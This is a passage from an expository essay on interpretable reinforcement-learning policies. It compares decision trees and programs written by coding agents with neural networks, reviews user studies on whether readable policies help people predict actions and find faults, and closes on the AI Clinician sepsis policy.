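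SPOT, Xiong and colleagues' method, divides the work into smaller steps. It holds its estimate of each state's value fixed, searches for the best tree given those values, calculates how much reward that tree would get, and repeats. The search within a step is much easier to split among processors. For one such step on the FireWire task, a standard solver took over three hours, while SPOT's parallel search took 16 seconds.

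Xiong and colleagues prove that SPOT finds an optimal tree when some tree of the permitted size does as well as the best policy of any form. Their proof does not cover tasks where every tree of that size does worse. On those tasks, SPOT may stop at a tree that is not the best of its size, even if it solves every step perfectly. Its scores are therefore a lower bound on what small trees can achieve.

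Some of these minimums are high. On a model of a wireless network with 6,825 states, SPOT found a tree of depth 3 that scored 0.997. In the same hour, OMDT reached 0.987 at depth 3 but only 0.377 at depth 4. This drop, too, can only come from the search. On a pursuit game with 625 states, SPOT scored 0.84 at depth 3 and 0.92 at depth 4.

Other cases remain ambiguous. On the largest task, a 7,958-state model of how computers share a communication channel, every tree of depth 3 or 4 scored close to zero. On a variant of this kind of model with 1.5 million states, Andriushchenko and colleagues cut a tree from 236 tests to 22 and lost less than 1% of performance. A tree with 22 tests needs at least five levels, more than Xiong and colleagues allowed. The smaller model may also have good readable policies in trees slightly larger than those they searched.

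Andriushchenko and colleagues' method is also exact if it runs to completion. It computes the best policy of any form within a group of candidates and discards the whole group if that policy cannot beat the best tree found so far. Otherwise, it checks whether a small tree can express the policy, and if not, splits the group and continues. In one of their mazes, where moves sometimes go astray, the optimal policy reaches the exit in 12.8 steps on average and needs a tree of depth 4. The best tree of depth 2 takes 13.3 steps. Limiting the tree to depth 2 therefore adds half a step, which many people would accept for a policy they can understand quickly.

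All three methods need the probability of every transition, whereas Demirović and colleagues need only a simulator. They search all the trees that can be built from a fixed list of thresholds and keep the one that reaches the goal fastest, skipping any that could not behave differently from a tree they have already run. For example, if a feature never took a value between 1 and 2 during a run, moving a threshold from 1 to 2 would have changed nothing. The tree they keep is guaranteed to be the fastest only for the chosen starting states and thresholds, and the simulator has to be deterministic. The number of trees also grows exponentially with the number of tests.

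On the small tasks where researchers can compute the answer, most of the return that trees of depth 3 or 4 lose is due to how they are trained, although trees of depth 1 or 2 often lose a lot because they are too small to represent a better policy. This supports Rudin's expectation that extra effort will often uncover a good simple model. It is weak evidence about robots, since researchers chose these tasks partly because they were small enough to solve. Half-cheetah has 17 features, and dividing each into only ten intervals would give 10¹⁷ states, far more than any of these methods can handle.

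## Where the argument breaks down in complex environments

In half-cheetah, a tree receives 17 named measurements, such as the angle of a joint, whereas a camera would give it tens of thousands of unnamed numbers. In other environments, the right action depends on a combination of measurements, on something that happened earlier, or on what might happen many moves ahead. Small trees perform poorly in each of these cases for a different reason, so Rudin's argument fails there if a readable policy has to be a small tree. Since 2025, however, language models have written readable programs that overcome several of these difficulties.

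### Images and named features

A colour frame from an Atari game contains 210 × 160 × 3 = 100,800 numbers. A decision tree could test whether the red value of one pixel is at most 140, but a reader would learn almost nothing from the answer, and it would be of little use to the controller. If the ball moves two pixels to the left, the answer may change although the game has hardly changed, and a tree that finds the ball by testing pixels needs separate branches for each position the ball could be in.

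Compressing the image makes the tree smaller but doesn't make its tests more meaningful. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2026) uses a neural network to reduce frames of Ms Pac-Man to 16 features, then fits a tree that imitates the agent. The tree first tests whether feature 12 is at most 14,173.283. Anyone can follow the path from there to an action, so the tree is simulatable. But it is not decomposable, because nobody can say whether feature 12 stands for a ghost, a pellet or a mixture of the two. Qian and Zhao list this loss of meaning as a limitation.

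*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) introduces INTERPRETER, a method that instead takes as input the present and previous coordinates of every object on the screen. It distils a network into a tree, much as VIPER does, and prints the tree as a short Python program. A test in the tree can subtract one feature from another, so the program for Pong can check how far the paddle is from the ball. It makes its decisions with six if-statements and scores 15.5 out of a possible 21.

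With 64 nodes, INTERPRETER's tree programs matched or beat their networks on six of eight Atari games, but not on Tennis. When each test could use only one feature, no tree came close to its network, however many nodes it had.

An object list makes each test meaningful, but it limits what the policy can respond to. Kohler and colleagues point out that in Seaquest, a submarine game, an agent cannot learn to act on its oxygen level if the list leaves out the oxygen gauge. In Ms Pac-Man, an object detector may treat the maze walls as background.

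Quentin Delfosse and colleagues went a step further in 2024 with concept-bottleneck agents, which turn the object list into named relations, such as the distance between two objects or a ball's trajectory, before any rule uses them. The INTERPRETER paper credits this as the first method to consistently produce readable policies for Atari games, but notes that it relies on a language model to define the relations and on human experts to narrow them down.

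In *Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning via Vision-Language Models* (2025), a model that handles both images and text chooses the features. For a skiing game, it chose the positions of the skier, the next gate and the nearest tree, plus the skier's sideways speed. A second model writes code to measure these features, but the code runs about 20,000 times too slowly for training, so the researchers train a small neural network to imitate it. A decision tree then chooses actions from the network's output. On all three tasks, the decision trees performed nearly as well as a network that worked directly from the images, and better than a network that received the same features.

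The tree is readable, but it now relies on an opaque network to interpret the camera images. In one of the tasks, a small grid world, this network got four yes/no features right in 100%, 97.9%, 97.5% and 97.2% of test images. If the errors are independent, at least one of the four is wrong in about 7% of images. The network's answers were scored against the generated code, so these figures would not reveal a mistake in the code itself. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) describes a similar weakness in robot programs that call a vision model. The programs don't check the vision model's output, so its errors compound in later steps.

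Moving the opacity into perception still has advantages. Whether there is a pedestrian ten metres ahead has a right answer, so people can label thousands of images and measure how often the network is wrong. The right steering angle is harder to label. After an accident, investigators can compare the recorded features with the recorded images to find out whether the vision network produced the wrong features or the tree selected a bad action. They cannot separate these two kinds of error in a single network that maps camera images directly to steering.

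Perception doesn't always need a neural network. In Jiayi Weng's essay *Learning Beyond Gradients* (2026), a coding agent, a language model that runs and revises its own code, wrote a program that plays the game Breakout. The program finds the ball, paddle and bricks by their colours and reaches the maximum score of 864. But colours in Atari games don't change with the weather or the time of day, as they do outdoors. Weng cannot imagine an agent writing code that recognises objects in ordinary photographs without using a neural network.

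### Slanted boundaries and staircases

Robots often have named measurements, but the right action depends on several of them together. Suppose a lander measures its tilt x and its spin y, both on a scale from 0 to 1. It should fire its left engine if x + y > 1 and its right engine otherwise. The boundary between the two actions is a diagonal line on a graph of x against y. A decision tree that tests one measurement at a time can only divide the graph into rectangles, so it has to approximate the diagonal with a staircase.

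The number of leaves it needs follows from a short calculation. Take any leaf whose rectangle the diagonal crosses, and let t be the width of the crossing, measured along the x-axis. The leaf has a single action, so at least a triangle of area t²/2 gets the wrong one. The widths of all the crossings add up to 1, and the total error is smallest when they are equal. With L leaves, the share of states that get the wrong action is therefore at least

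L × (1/L)² / 2 = 1/(2L)

An evenly spaced staircase achieves exactly this.

| States with the wrong action | Leaves | Axis-aligned tests |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 4 |
| 1% | 50 | 49 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 499 |

A single oblique test, x + y > 1, has no error. As in the theorem about mazes, the required tree size grows quickly with the number of features. If the rule adds three measurements instead of two, a staircase with 1% error needs around 1,000 leaves.

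However, the share of wrong actions overstates how bad the staircase is, because every mistake lies close to the diagonal, where the two actions are often almost equally good. If the value lost by a wrong action grows in proportion to its distance from the boundary, doubling the number of leaves halves the share of wrong actions but cuts the lost value to a quarter. A coarse staircase may then be good enough, though this is less likely where small errors build up, as they can when a robot is balancing.

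Continuous actions are even harder for decision trees to represent. Suppose the lander should apply a force of x + y, where x and y each range from 0 to 1, and an error of 0.05 is acceptable. A leaf with a fixed force can then cover only a rectangle in which x + y varies by at most 0.1. The largest such rectangle measures 0.05 by 0.05, so the tree needs at least 400 leaves. A single leaf containing the formula x + y could replace them all and avoid the sudden jumps in force that the distilled pendulum tree produced.

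INTERPRETER's programs, which use oblique tests, matched their network on half-cheetah, a simulated robot. Ringer and Tokic's tree, limited to 1,024 leaves, earned 44% less return than its network on the same task. The two teams used different networks, but the comparison suggests that much of that loss comes from the kind of test, and that a small tree can control half-cheetah well. INTERPRETER failed on two other simulated robots, the one-legged Hopper and Walker2d, possibly because its tests could subtract one feature from another but not weight them differently, or because it fitted the tests one at a time with CART.

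How hard a test is to read depends on what it combines. Subtracting the ball's height from the paddle's height gives a distance, which is easier to understand than either number separately. But INTERPRETER's program for Seaquest also subtracts a submarine's horizontal position from a shark's vertical position, which has no obvious meaning. INTERPRETER also copied an expert's rule for fertilising maize, which gives fixed amounts of nitrogen 39, 45 and 80 days after planting. The resulting program always chooses the same amounts as the expert, but its tests subtract the number of days, the weight of the grain and the total plant mass from the amount of nitrogen, so a farmer reading it would struggle to recognise the three dates.

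Formulas at the leaves also give people more to work through. In the skiing game and the other tasks with named features, each leaf holds a short weighted sum for every available action, and the tree converts the results into probabilities. With six actions, someone checking one decision must follow the tests and then calculate six sums. The paper limits each sum to a few features, which keeps the arithmetic manageable. It compares these trees with if-else trees that language models wrote without any training, but not with trained trees that have a fixed action at each leaf, so it is unknown how much return the formulas add on those tasks.

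### Actions that depend on the past

A tree that receives only the current observation has to choose the same action whenever that observation recurs. In one standard test of memory, the agent sees an object at the start, walks down a corridor and reaches a fork with a different object on each side. It succeeds if it goes to the object that matches the first one. The first object is out of sight at the fork, so even the best tree without memory succeeds only half the time, however many leaves it has. Similarly, a patient's current blood sugar doesn't show how much insulin was injected an hour ago and has yet to take effect.

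When an interpretable policy needs information about the past, the simplest remedy is to add earlier measurements as features. INTERPRETER's programs receive each object's previous position, which is enough to calculate its speed. This works well when the relevant moment is a fixed and short time ago. If that moment could be anywhere in the last 100 steps, a task with ten measurements per step needs 1,000 features.

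A better remedy for the fork is to store only the fact that matters. The policy writes "key" or "ball" in its memory when it sees the first object, and at the fork it turns towards the matching object. These rules are still easy to read, but to explain an action, an investigator now needs a record of the memory's contents as well as the observation. Someone approving the policy also has to check every rule that can change the memory.

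Programs routinely store information in this way. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the source code of such a memory task and asked it to write a policy. Its programs reached 80% success after an average of 1,221 practice steps and succeeded in every test episode. Two neural methods did not reach 80% in ten million steps. One of them, DreamerV3, has a memory, so having a memory isn't enough if the network doesn't learn what to store in it.

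Memory also matters when actions take time to have an effect. In a task from Garnier, Viquerat and Hachem (2026), in *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents*, five small jets smooth out the waves in a thin film of liquid. The sensors are upstream of the jets, so a controller that reacts at once acts before the wave arrives. A coding agent found the following rule for each jet:

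1. Describe the passing wave by a single number, based on the average flow, its slope and its curvature.
2. Take the value of that number from 11 steps ago and multiply it by about −0.35, with a slightly weaker response at each successive jet.
3. Add a small constant, and ignore the result if it is close to zero.
4. Set the jet to 16% of the new value plus 84% of its previous setting, so that it changes smoothly.

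The whole controller depends on about nine constants. An engineer can see that the 11-step delay gives the wave time to reach the jet, but the rule that describes the wave's shape has no such simple justification.

### Games that need search

In Go, moving one stone by one point can turn a winning position into a losing one many moves later. Positions that look almost the same may therefore need different moves, so a decision tree has to keep dividing them into smaller groups. The strongest Go programs combine a neural network with a search through possible continuations.

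A very short program could also play Go perfectly. It would work out the result of each legal move, assuming both players then played as well as possible, and choose the move with the best result. Anyone can understand this program, but no computer could finish running it, because the full board has about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions. Nobody has found a compact policy that plays well and runs fast enough to use.

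That failure doesn't prove that no such policy exists, since algorithms often missed a perfect readable policy even in the four-cell grid world. Mathematicians have proved that, under one common version of the rules, the time needed for perfect play grows exponentially with the size of the board in the worst case. But the theorem concerns perfect play on ever larger boards, so there may still be a compact policy that plays very well on the ordinary one. Even if such policies exist, a hospital or a car manufacturer can't deploy one until someone finds it.

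A long plan can also be readable and still be a poor policy. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, rewards come only after long sequences of correct moves. A coding agent in *Learning Beyond Gradients* scored 400 points with a fixed list of 86 manoeuvres. Anyone can read the list, but the program follows it without responding to what happens on the screen. If a manoeuvre goes wrong, the remaining ones no longer fit the situation. Weng concludes that such games need programs that can search, remember and recover from failures.

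Readable code can include a search over possible actions. For Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, Weng's coding agent first wrote a rhythmic gait using wave formulas with corrections for balance, which scored about 3,160. It then added a planner that, at every step, tests small random corrections to the gait's action in a physics simulator and applies the first step of the best one. This raised the score to about 6,000, within the usual range for neural networks. A similar program for half-cheetah scored 11,837, above the 8,898 of Ringer and Tokic's network, though the versions of the task may differ.

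These programs are much harder to work through by hand than a tree. One version for Ant compared 48 sequences of corrections, each eight steps long, before every action, so a reader would have to calculate 384 steps of physics to check a single action. The corrections are also random, so the program may act differently the next time it is in the same state. A reader can still check the formula that scores the plans and the simulator that predicts their results. This may reveal a badly chosen goal or a false assumption about friction, but it doesn't show which action each state leads to.

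### Programs written by language models

A tree printed as if-statements is a simple program. More general programs can also store values, repeat a step for every enemy on the screen and use any formula. Before language models could write good code, researchers usually searched for policies in small, purpose-built languages, which limited the policies they could find. *DiPRL* (2026), which still uses this approach, acknowledges that if a task needs loops and the language has none, the search may produce a readable but inferior program. A language model can write in Python, which has loops and the other general features these small languages may lack.

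In *Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2025) keep a pool of 16 programs. They repeatedly show a language model some of the better ones, with pictures of how they behaved, ask for an improved version, run it, and keep the best 16. On new tracks in Car Racing, which uses image input, the resulting programs scored 96.4 out of 100 on average, compared with 94.5 for neural networks trained with PPO. Without the pictures, the same search reached only 79.3. In *Learning Game-Playing Agents with Generative Code Optimization*, Kuang, Rong and colleagues (2025) also report Python programs that compete with neural networks on Atari games after much less practice.

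In 2026, Weng extended the approach to 57 Atari games, giving coding agents three attempts at each game using the screen as input and three using the game's memory. On a common scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1, the agents' programs had a median of 0.83 when the better type of input was chosen for each game. Two implementations of PPO had medians of 0.80 and 0.98. The programs did better on some games and much worse on others.

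Garnier and colleagues compared programs and neural networks on 13 problems of controlling liquids and gases, giving both the same amount of simulation. The programs scored higher than the best network on eight problems, matched it on two and scored lower on three. The programs could not contain neural networks, and the coding agents that wrote them could not look at the simulator's code. On a task with fluid flowing past a cylinder, the best program scored slightly below the best network. However, when the team ran the controllers for 400 steps instead of the 80 used in training, the program stayed stable, while a network trained with PPO did not.

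Zhang and colleagues' programs outperformed networks trained without a model of the environment on 15 of 16 tasks, including team battles in the strategy game StarCraft. One rule in a StarCraft program makes a long-range unit retreat when the nearest enemy of a certain type comes within a distance of 2.8. The limit rises to 5.7 for a few steps after the unit attacks, a tactic players would recognise as "hit and run". The programs did less well on a walking robot, where DreamerV3 scored higher, and on several robot tasks where the language model could work only from recorded data.

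| Task | Programs | Best neural method compared | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander, new landings | 0.819 | 0.846 | Hu and colleagues |
| Car Racing, new tracks | 96.4 | 94.5 | Hu and colleagues |
| 57 Atari games, median | 0.83 | 0.98 | *Learning Beyond Gradients* |
| Large maze, recorded data | 219 | 89 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Half-cheetah, recorded data of medium quality | 42 | 49 | Zhang and colleagues |
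| Hopper, mixed recorded data | 26 | 95 | Zhang and colleagues |

Higher scores are better throughout, but each group of tasks uses its own scale.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that complex tasks need neural policies. They also support premise 5 of Rudin's argument, which her proposed rule depends on. In 2018, a company could have avoided the rule by truthfully saying that nobody knew of a readable policy for most of these tasks. Now it would have to try a coding agent first, which cost about $12 per task in Garnier and colleagues' experiments, not counting the simulations.

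The evidence is weaker for roads and hospitals. Zhang and colleagues gave the language model the exact source code of each environment, and no such code exists for traffic or a patient's body. Weng's planners for Ant and half-cheetah rely on a simulator that matches the robot. Garnier and colleagues' agents had no access to the source code, which makes their results more relevant, but they could still test each program in simulation as often as the budget allowed. A team that has only recorded data works under the conditions in which Zhang and colleagues' programs did worst on robots.

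A policy written in code can also be unreadable. For half-cheetah, one of Zhang and colleagues' programs used kernel regression, a statistical method that calculates each action by comparing the present state with recorded examples and giving more weight to similar ones. The team had supplied 10,000 recorded steps. The code for the method is short, but a person can't read the policy from those examples any more than from a network's parameters. Garnier and colleagues' ban on opaque learned models would help a regulator here, since it applies to everything the program loads as well as to the code.

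### When a program stops being readable

Published programs vary in length as much as trees do. INTERPRETER's program for Pong has about 20 lines, and the flow controller for the liquid film is a few formulas. The most elaborate game-playing programs in *RevengeBench* (2026), a test of how well AI can reconstruct a hidden policy from its behaviour, have about 500 lines. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026), which trains programs to schedule work, limits each program to four levels of nested conditions because people find large programs hard to understand, even though it proves that deeper programs can perform better.

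Weng argues that line count is a poor measure, since 500 lines in clearly separate parts may be easier to maintain than 80 lines that all affect one another. A small calculation supports this. A tree with 20 tests has 21 leaves, or possible outcomes, while a program with ten if-statements in a row can produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of outcomes. A reader can take the statements one at a time if each controls something different, such as one joint of a robot, but has to consider the combinations if they all adjust the same number.

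The Breakout program is an example of the second kind. It predicts where the ball will land and moves the paddle there. If about 1,000 steps pass without a reward, one rule shifts the target by up to 12 pixels to knock the ball out of a repeating path. Other rules reduce this shift as the ball approaches, stop the paddle from running too far ahead of a fast, low ball, and correct the paddle's position near the end of the game. The coding agent added these rules in stages, and together they raised the score from 387 to 864. But to predict where the paddle will go, a reader has to know which rules are active and how long ago the last reward came.

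Weng's standard is also whether a coding agent can maintain the program, which is less demanding than whether a person can approve it. Hu and colleagues asked 20 graduate students in computer science to review their programs, and the students said they could understand the code, but nobody tested whether they could predict what it would do. Length matters less when investigating a single decision, because a computer can record which lines ran and what values they used, and the investigator can skip the rest. Approving a 500-line policy before it goes into service is much harder, and in practice would depend on tests and proofs, as it does for a network.

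People may also ask a language model to explain a long program, as *Scheduling That Speaks* does. Such an explanation is post hoc, so it brings back the fidelity gap. Kohler and colleagues warn that the language model may describe its prior knowledge of a game instead of what the program does. The gap is easier to close than with a network, though, because a reader who doubts a sentence of the explanation can check the lines of code it refers to.

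## Whether readable policies help people find faults

The case for readable policies assumes that people who have to approve a policy, such as a 50-node tree or a 500-line program, find more faults in it when they can read its rules. Most experiments have tested an easier skill, predicting what a policy will do next, and many papers include no experiment with people. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning, only 16 of which had a user study.

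### Working out the next action

Silva and colleagues gave 15 people three policies for the cart-and-pole task: a decision tree, a rule list and a small neural network. The participants worked out by hand what each policy would do in five states, then rated how usable and interpretable each one was. They were significantly faster with the tree and the list, and rated both well above the network. The type of policy accounted for about 58% of the variation in ratings, after allowing for differences between participants.

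The researchers had simplified the network so that people could calculate its output. When the participants saw the full version afterwards, they consistently said they would have given up. But an engineer can find out what a network does in a given state by running it. The experiment shows that people can trace how a tree gets from a state to an action, but not that they would notice a bad rule.

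*Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies* (Tambwekar and Gombolay, 2023) tested different presentations of the same policy. In the study, 231 online participants watched four short clips of a simulated car on a three-lane highway and predicted its next few actions. They then answered the same questions with a description of the car's policy, given as a decision tree, a program, text generated from the tree, or a tidier version of that text.

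The researchers estimated by regression that people with the tree got about 1.3 more of the four answers right than people with the tidier text, and 1.1 more than people with the basic text. Yet participants rated the tidier text as more useful than the tree. The less experience they had in computer science, the better the tidier text did relative to the tree.

This study came close to testing whether people can find faults. At the start, some participants watched a policy drive the car to the finish line, and others watched the same policy crash it. Those who saw the crash viewed the system less favorably but predicted its actions just as well. They then received a description of the policy, but nobody asked them to work out why the car had crashed.

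Newer studies use similar tasks. In *ReShap* (2026), participants infer an Atari agent's action from a readable policy and rate how much they trust the agents in pairs of clips. Kohler and colleagues asked 19 machine-learning practitioners to rate four kinds of policy for Pong, and INTERPRETER's programs were rated highest for explainability, interpretability and trust. Such ratings cannot show that oversight has improved, because someone who understands a faulty policy should trust it less.

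### Clear models and missed mistakes

The best evidence on catching mistakes comes from prediction tasks. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices, most of them with help from a model. The model was a weighted sum of two or eight features. Some participants saw the weights, such as $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, while others saw only the predicted price. Within each experiment, everyone saw the same apartments.

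People who saw the weights of a two-feature model of apartment prices were much better at predicting its output, by roughly 0.9 standard deviations in the first experiment. People who saw all the weights of an eight-feature model were the worst at predicting its output. Seeing the two weights did not make people follow the model more closely on ordinary apartments, where they would have done better to accept its price.

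The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it far too high because it adds the same amount for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. The figures in the table, converted from the published test statistics, show how much closer people stayed to this price when they could see the weights.

| Experiment | People | Effect of seeing the weights, in standard deviations |
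|---|---|---|
| 1. New York prices | 998 | 0.19 closer to the bad price |
| 2. Prices scaled down to typical US levels | 598 | 0.34 closer |
| 3. People estimate the price before seeing the model | 802 | 0.01 closer |
| 4. No warning | 397 | 0.37 closer |
| 4. Warning that the apartment is unusual | 403 | No difference |

Seeing the weights made people worse at correcting the mistake, unless they had already formed their own view or read a warning. In the 2021 version of the paper, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tentatively attributed this to information overload. People who are focused on the weights may not notice that the apartment is odd. The effects are small to moderate. The participants were laypeople using a linear formula, so trained operators with a decision tree might do better.

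Readability did help the researchers themselves. They designed the misleading apartment by reading the model's weights, which showed that it would overvalue extra bathrooms, and they note that this would have been harder with a black box. The same weights helped people looking for the model's weak points in advance but hindered people judging one case after another. In control, the first group resembles engineers who review a policy before deployment, and the second resembles operators who supervise it.

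### The wall-follower in DistShift

Marton and colleagues describe a review of the first kind. In DistShift, a small grid world, an agent has to cross a room to a goal without stepping into lava. The goal is always in the top right corner, and the lava never moves. SYMPOL's tree solved the task consistently, and its average score of 0.939 was close to the neural network's 0.951.

When the researchers read the tree, they found that it had learned to follow the wall rather than seek the goal. It did this by keeping an empty square on the agent's left. It also kept the agent from stepping into lava, but did not steer it around the lava. These rules were enough in the training room, where following the wall leads to the goal.

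The researchers then moved the goal and the lava, and the agent got stuck, as they had expected from reading the tree. They retrained SYMPOL on rooms with random layouts, a technique called domain randomisation. With the new tree, the agent solved the changed room. It avoids walls and lava and walks into the goal when the goal is in view. It still receives only a three-by-three block of squares, so it cannot head straight for a goal on the far side of the room.

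An agent that seeks the goal and an agent that follows the wall can take the same path in the training room, much as the taxi networks acted alike on five jobs. Reading the tree helped because it showed which kind of agent this was and what test could confirm it.

However, the case is limited evidence about human oversight. The readers had built the method themselves and chose an environment designed to expose this kind of failure. Independent readers who did not know whether the tree had a fault might have missed it. The case also did not include a comparison with a tester who only watched behaviour, and who might well have moved the goal early on and found the fault within a few episodes.

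Moving the goal would also have exposed the fault in a neural network. Marton and colleagues report that unreadable policies fail in the same way, but argue that the fault might go unnoticed without external methods or complex test cases. Moving the goal is a simple test, although someone has to think of it. An engineer could also have deployed and read a distilled tree instead of SYMPOL's directly trained one, since the distilled trees scored 0.952 and 0.954 on DistShift, slightly above SYMPOL's score.

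Kohler and colleagues give two more examples. Their Pong program used the opponent's height instead of the ball's in one of its six tests. The two heights are 99.9% correlated in normal play, so the mistake does little harm until the opponent stops moving after returning the ball. Correcting that one variable prevented the resulting drop in performance. In Seaquest, the submarine seldom brought the divers it had collected to the surface, because the game gives no reward for it. Adding one line to the program raised the share of cases in which it saved at least one diver from 18.6% to 98.5%.

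Quentin Delfosse and colleagues had already described both problems, so Kohler and his co-authors knew what to look for. The two cases are good evidence that people can easily repair a readable policy, but weaker evidence that reading one reveals faults nobody suspected.

### Plain rules that make a car weave

A reader can find wall-following in a tree because the rules themselves describe it. Other faults, such as the endless loop in the grid world, appear only in closed-loop behaviour. Suppose a car stays in its lane by following a tree with two tests:

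- If the sensor puts the car more than half a metre right of centre, move one metre left.
- Otherwise, if the sensor puts it more than half a metre left of centre, move one metre right.
- Otherwise, stay.

Now suppose the sensor reading is always one step old. The car starts one metre right of centre, where it has been for some time.

| Step | Actual position | Sensor reading | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
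| 0 | 1 m right | 1 m right | Move left |
| 1 | Centre | 1 m right | Move left |
| 2 | 1 m left | Centre | Stay |
| 3 | 1 m left | 1 m left | Move right |
| 4 | Centre | 1 m left | Move right |
| 5 | 1 m right | Centre | Stay |
| 6 | 1 m right | 1 m right | Move left |

At step 6, the position and the reading are the same as at step 0, so the car will weave across the lane forever. Yet each action is a sensible response to the reading. A person taking a test like the one Silva and colleagues set could work out every action correctly and still approve the policy.

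With an up-to-date reading, the same tree would centre the car in one move and keep it there. A person therefore can't tell from the tree alone whether the car will weave. They also need to know about the delay and follow its effects over several steps.

Once someone has seen the car weave, the tree becomes useful again, because an engineer can see from it that one-metre moves are too large when the reading is out of date. If the car instead moves half a metre at a time, and only when the reading is more than 0.75 metres from centre, it goes from one metre off centre to half a metre, reaches the centre on the next step and stays there.

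### Recognising what an agent is trying to do

*Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes testing separately whether people can predict an agent's next action and whether they can identify its goal. To test goal identification, Towers and his co-authors trained four agents to play Ms Pac-Man with different goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as fast as possible. They showed 100 people explanations of the agents' decisions and asked which goal each agent was pursuing. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

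| Explanation | What it covers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent acting in a similar situation | Future behaviour | 53.0% |
| Rewards the agent expects over the next 40 steps | Future rewards | 34.9% |
| Statement of the next action | One decision | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | One decision | 22.5% |

The statement of the next action is closest to what a person learns by working through a tree for one state. Participants received that action without having to work it out, and still did little better than guessing. When they said they were very confident, they were right only 20.8% of the time, though this is based on just 48 answers. The whole tree gives a reader more information than one action does, but the study did not test how much that would help.

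Explanations that predicted the future were not always useful either. The reward forecast mainly helped people identify the agent that was trying to lose a life, because its rewards were negative. For the other three goals, people's accuracy was close to chance. The videos worked better, but people who saw them still identified the dot-eating agent only 40.5% of the time.

People's preferences are a poor guide to which explanations work. Towers and colleagues found no correlation between accuracy and how well people thought they understood an explanation. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, a 2025 paper on teams of agents, similarly reports that a new kind of summary helped people answer questions about how the agents coordinate, but that people showed only a limited preference for it over side-by-side flowcharts.

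People can also learn how a policy behaves by working alongside it. In *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (Paleja, Chang and colleagues, 2024), 50 people played a cooking game with an AI teammate over several rounds. Teams improved more when people could edit the teammate's decision tree than when they could only read it. But teams with a black-box teammate performed better, and every approach did worse than a simple hand-written strategy for working together.

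The researchers had also examined an existing neural teammate by playing with it repeatedly, and they found a serious fault without reading any policy. The teammate coped when both players worked separately, but when the human tried to pass ingredients across the counter, it froze for about 80% of the remaining time.

In *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), people played the same game with a readable tree that predicts what its partner will do. The tree earned a higher average reward than two simplified versions on all five kitchen layouts. The researchers attribute the gain to these predictions, so it is not evidence that people benefited from reading the tree.

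### What a reader needs besides the policy

A reviewer needs a simulator as well as the tree. The apartment experiments suggest that reviewers should write down what they expect before running the simulator. For the lane-keeping tree, a reviewer might write "reaches the centre and stays there", and the first simulated run with the delay would prove this wrong. If the simulator leaves out the delay, its results will match the mistaken prediction.

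Long runs also need summarising. *SIA* (2026), which explains controllers for communication networks, draws a graph with a node for each type of action and arrows showing which actions follow which. For the lane-keeping car, such a graph would show the actions cycling between left and right, which the tree does not show. The researchers used their graphs to expose a flaw in the reward design of a controller that schedules users. They contrast these graphs with the trees of 3,200 to 5,000 nodes that an earlier method used to explain such controllers.

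A fixed summary may leave out the moment a person needs to see, so some tools let people search for it. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), graduate students had to find the event that made a faulty driving agent change its behaviour. Eight could request clips of particular situations, while five used a fixed set of highlights. This task is much closer to real fault-finding than predicting one action, but 13 people are too few for a reliable comparison.

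Operators have less time than reviewers, and they need to know what should happen next. The designers of the lane-keeping policy could give them a statement such as "a car that starts one metre off centre will be within 25 centimetres of the centre after two steps and stay there". An operator or an automatic alarm can check this without reading the tree, and engineers can sometimes prove it in advance by formal verification. A warning about unusual inputs may also help, as it did with the apartments.

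Because all of these tools also work with neural networks, a readable policy is less important for discovering that something is wrong. Its clearest advantage comes afterwards, when an engineer can trace the bad action to a rule and change it.

None of these studies directly compared how many faults people find by reading a policy with how many they find by watching it. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) used a suitable design for explained agents, in which 70 people were randomly assigned to receive explanations or none and then asked to identify the causes of an agent's failures. For readable policies, researchers could plant faults in some trees and leave others sound, to count false alarms as well. One group would read the trees, another would watch simulations, and a third would do both. If each person examined one tree, and readers found 70% of the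 faults while watchers found 50%, the experiment would need about 93 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

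## What has been chosen in medicine, vehicles, buildings and data centres

Hospitals, carmakers and computing companies have had to choose between readable and opaque controllers without the results of such an experiment. The choice depends largely on how well they can measure performance. A carmaker can test a gear-shifting policy in a simulator thousands of times, whereas a hospital usually has only the records of patients whom doctors have already treated.

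### The AI Clinician

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors treat it partly with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but they disagree about the doses. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues trained a policy that chooses one of five dose levels for each treatment every four hours. The reward was 100 if the patient survived and −100 if they died. The team sorted intensive care records into 750 clusters of similar patient states, counted how often each treatment led from one cluster to another, and solved the resulting MDP.

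The policy is therefore a table with 750 rows, not a neural network. It is still opaque, because each row groups patients who are similar across dozens of measurements, and a doctor cannot tell from the row what they have in common. The team explained the policy afterwards by using random forests, which are large collections of decision trees, to predict when it would give each drug. They then ranked the measurements by how much each contributed to the predictions.

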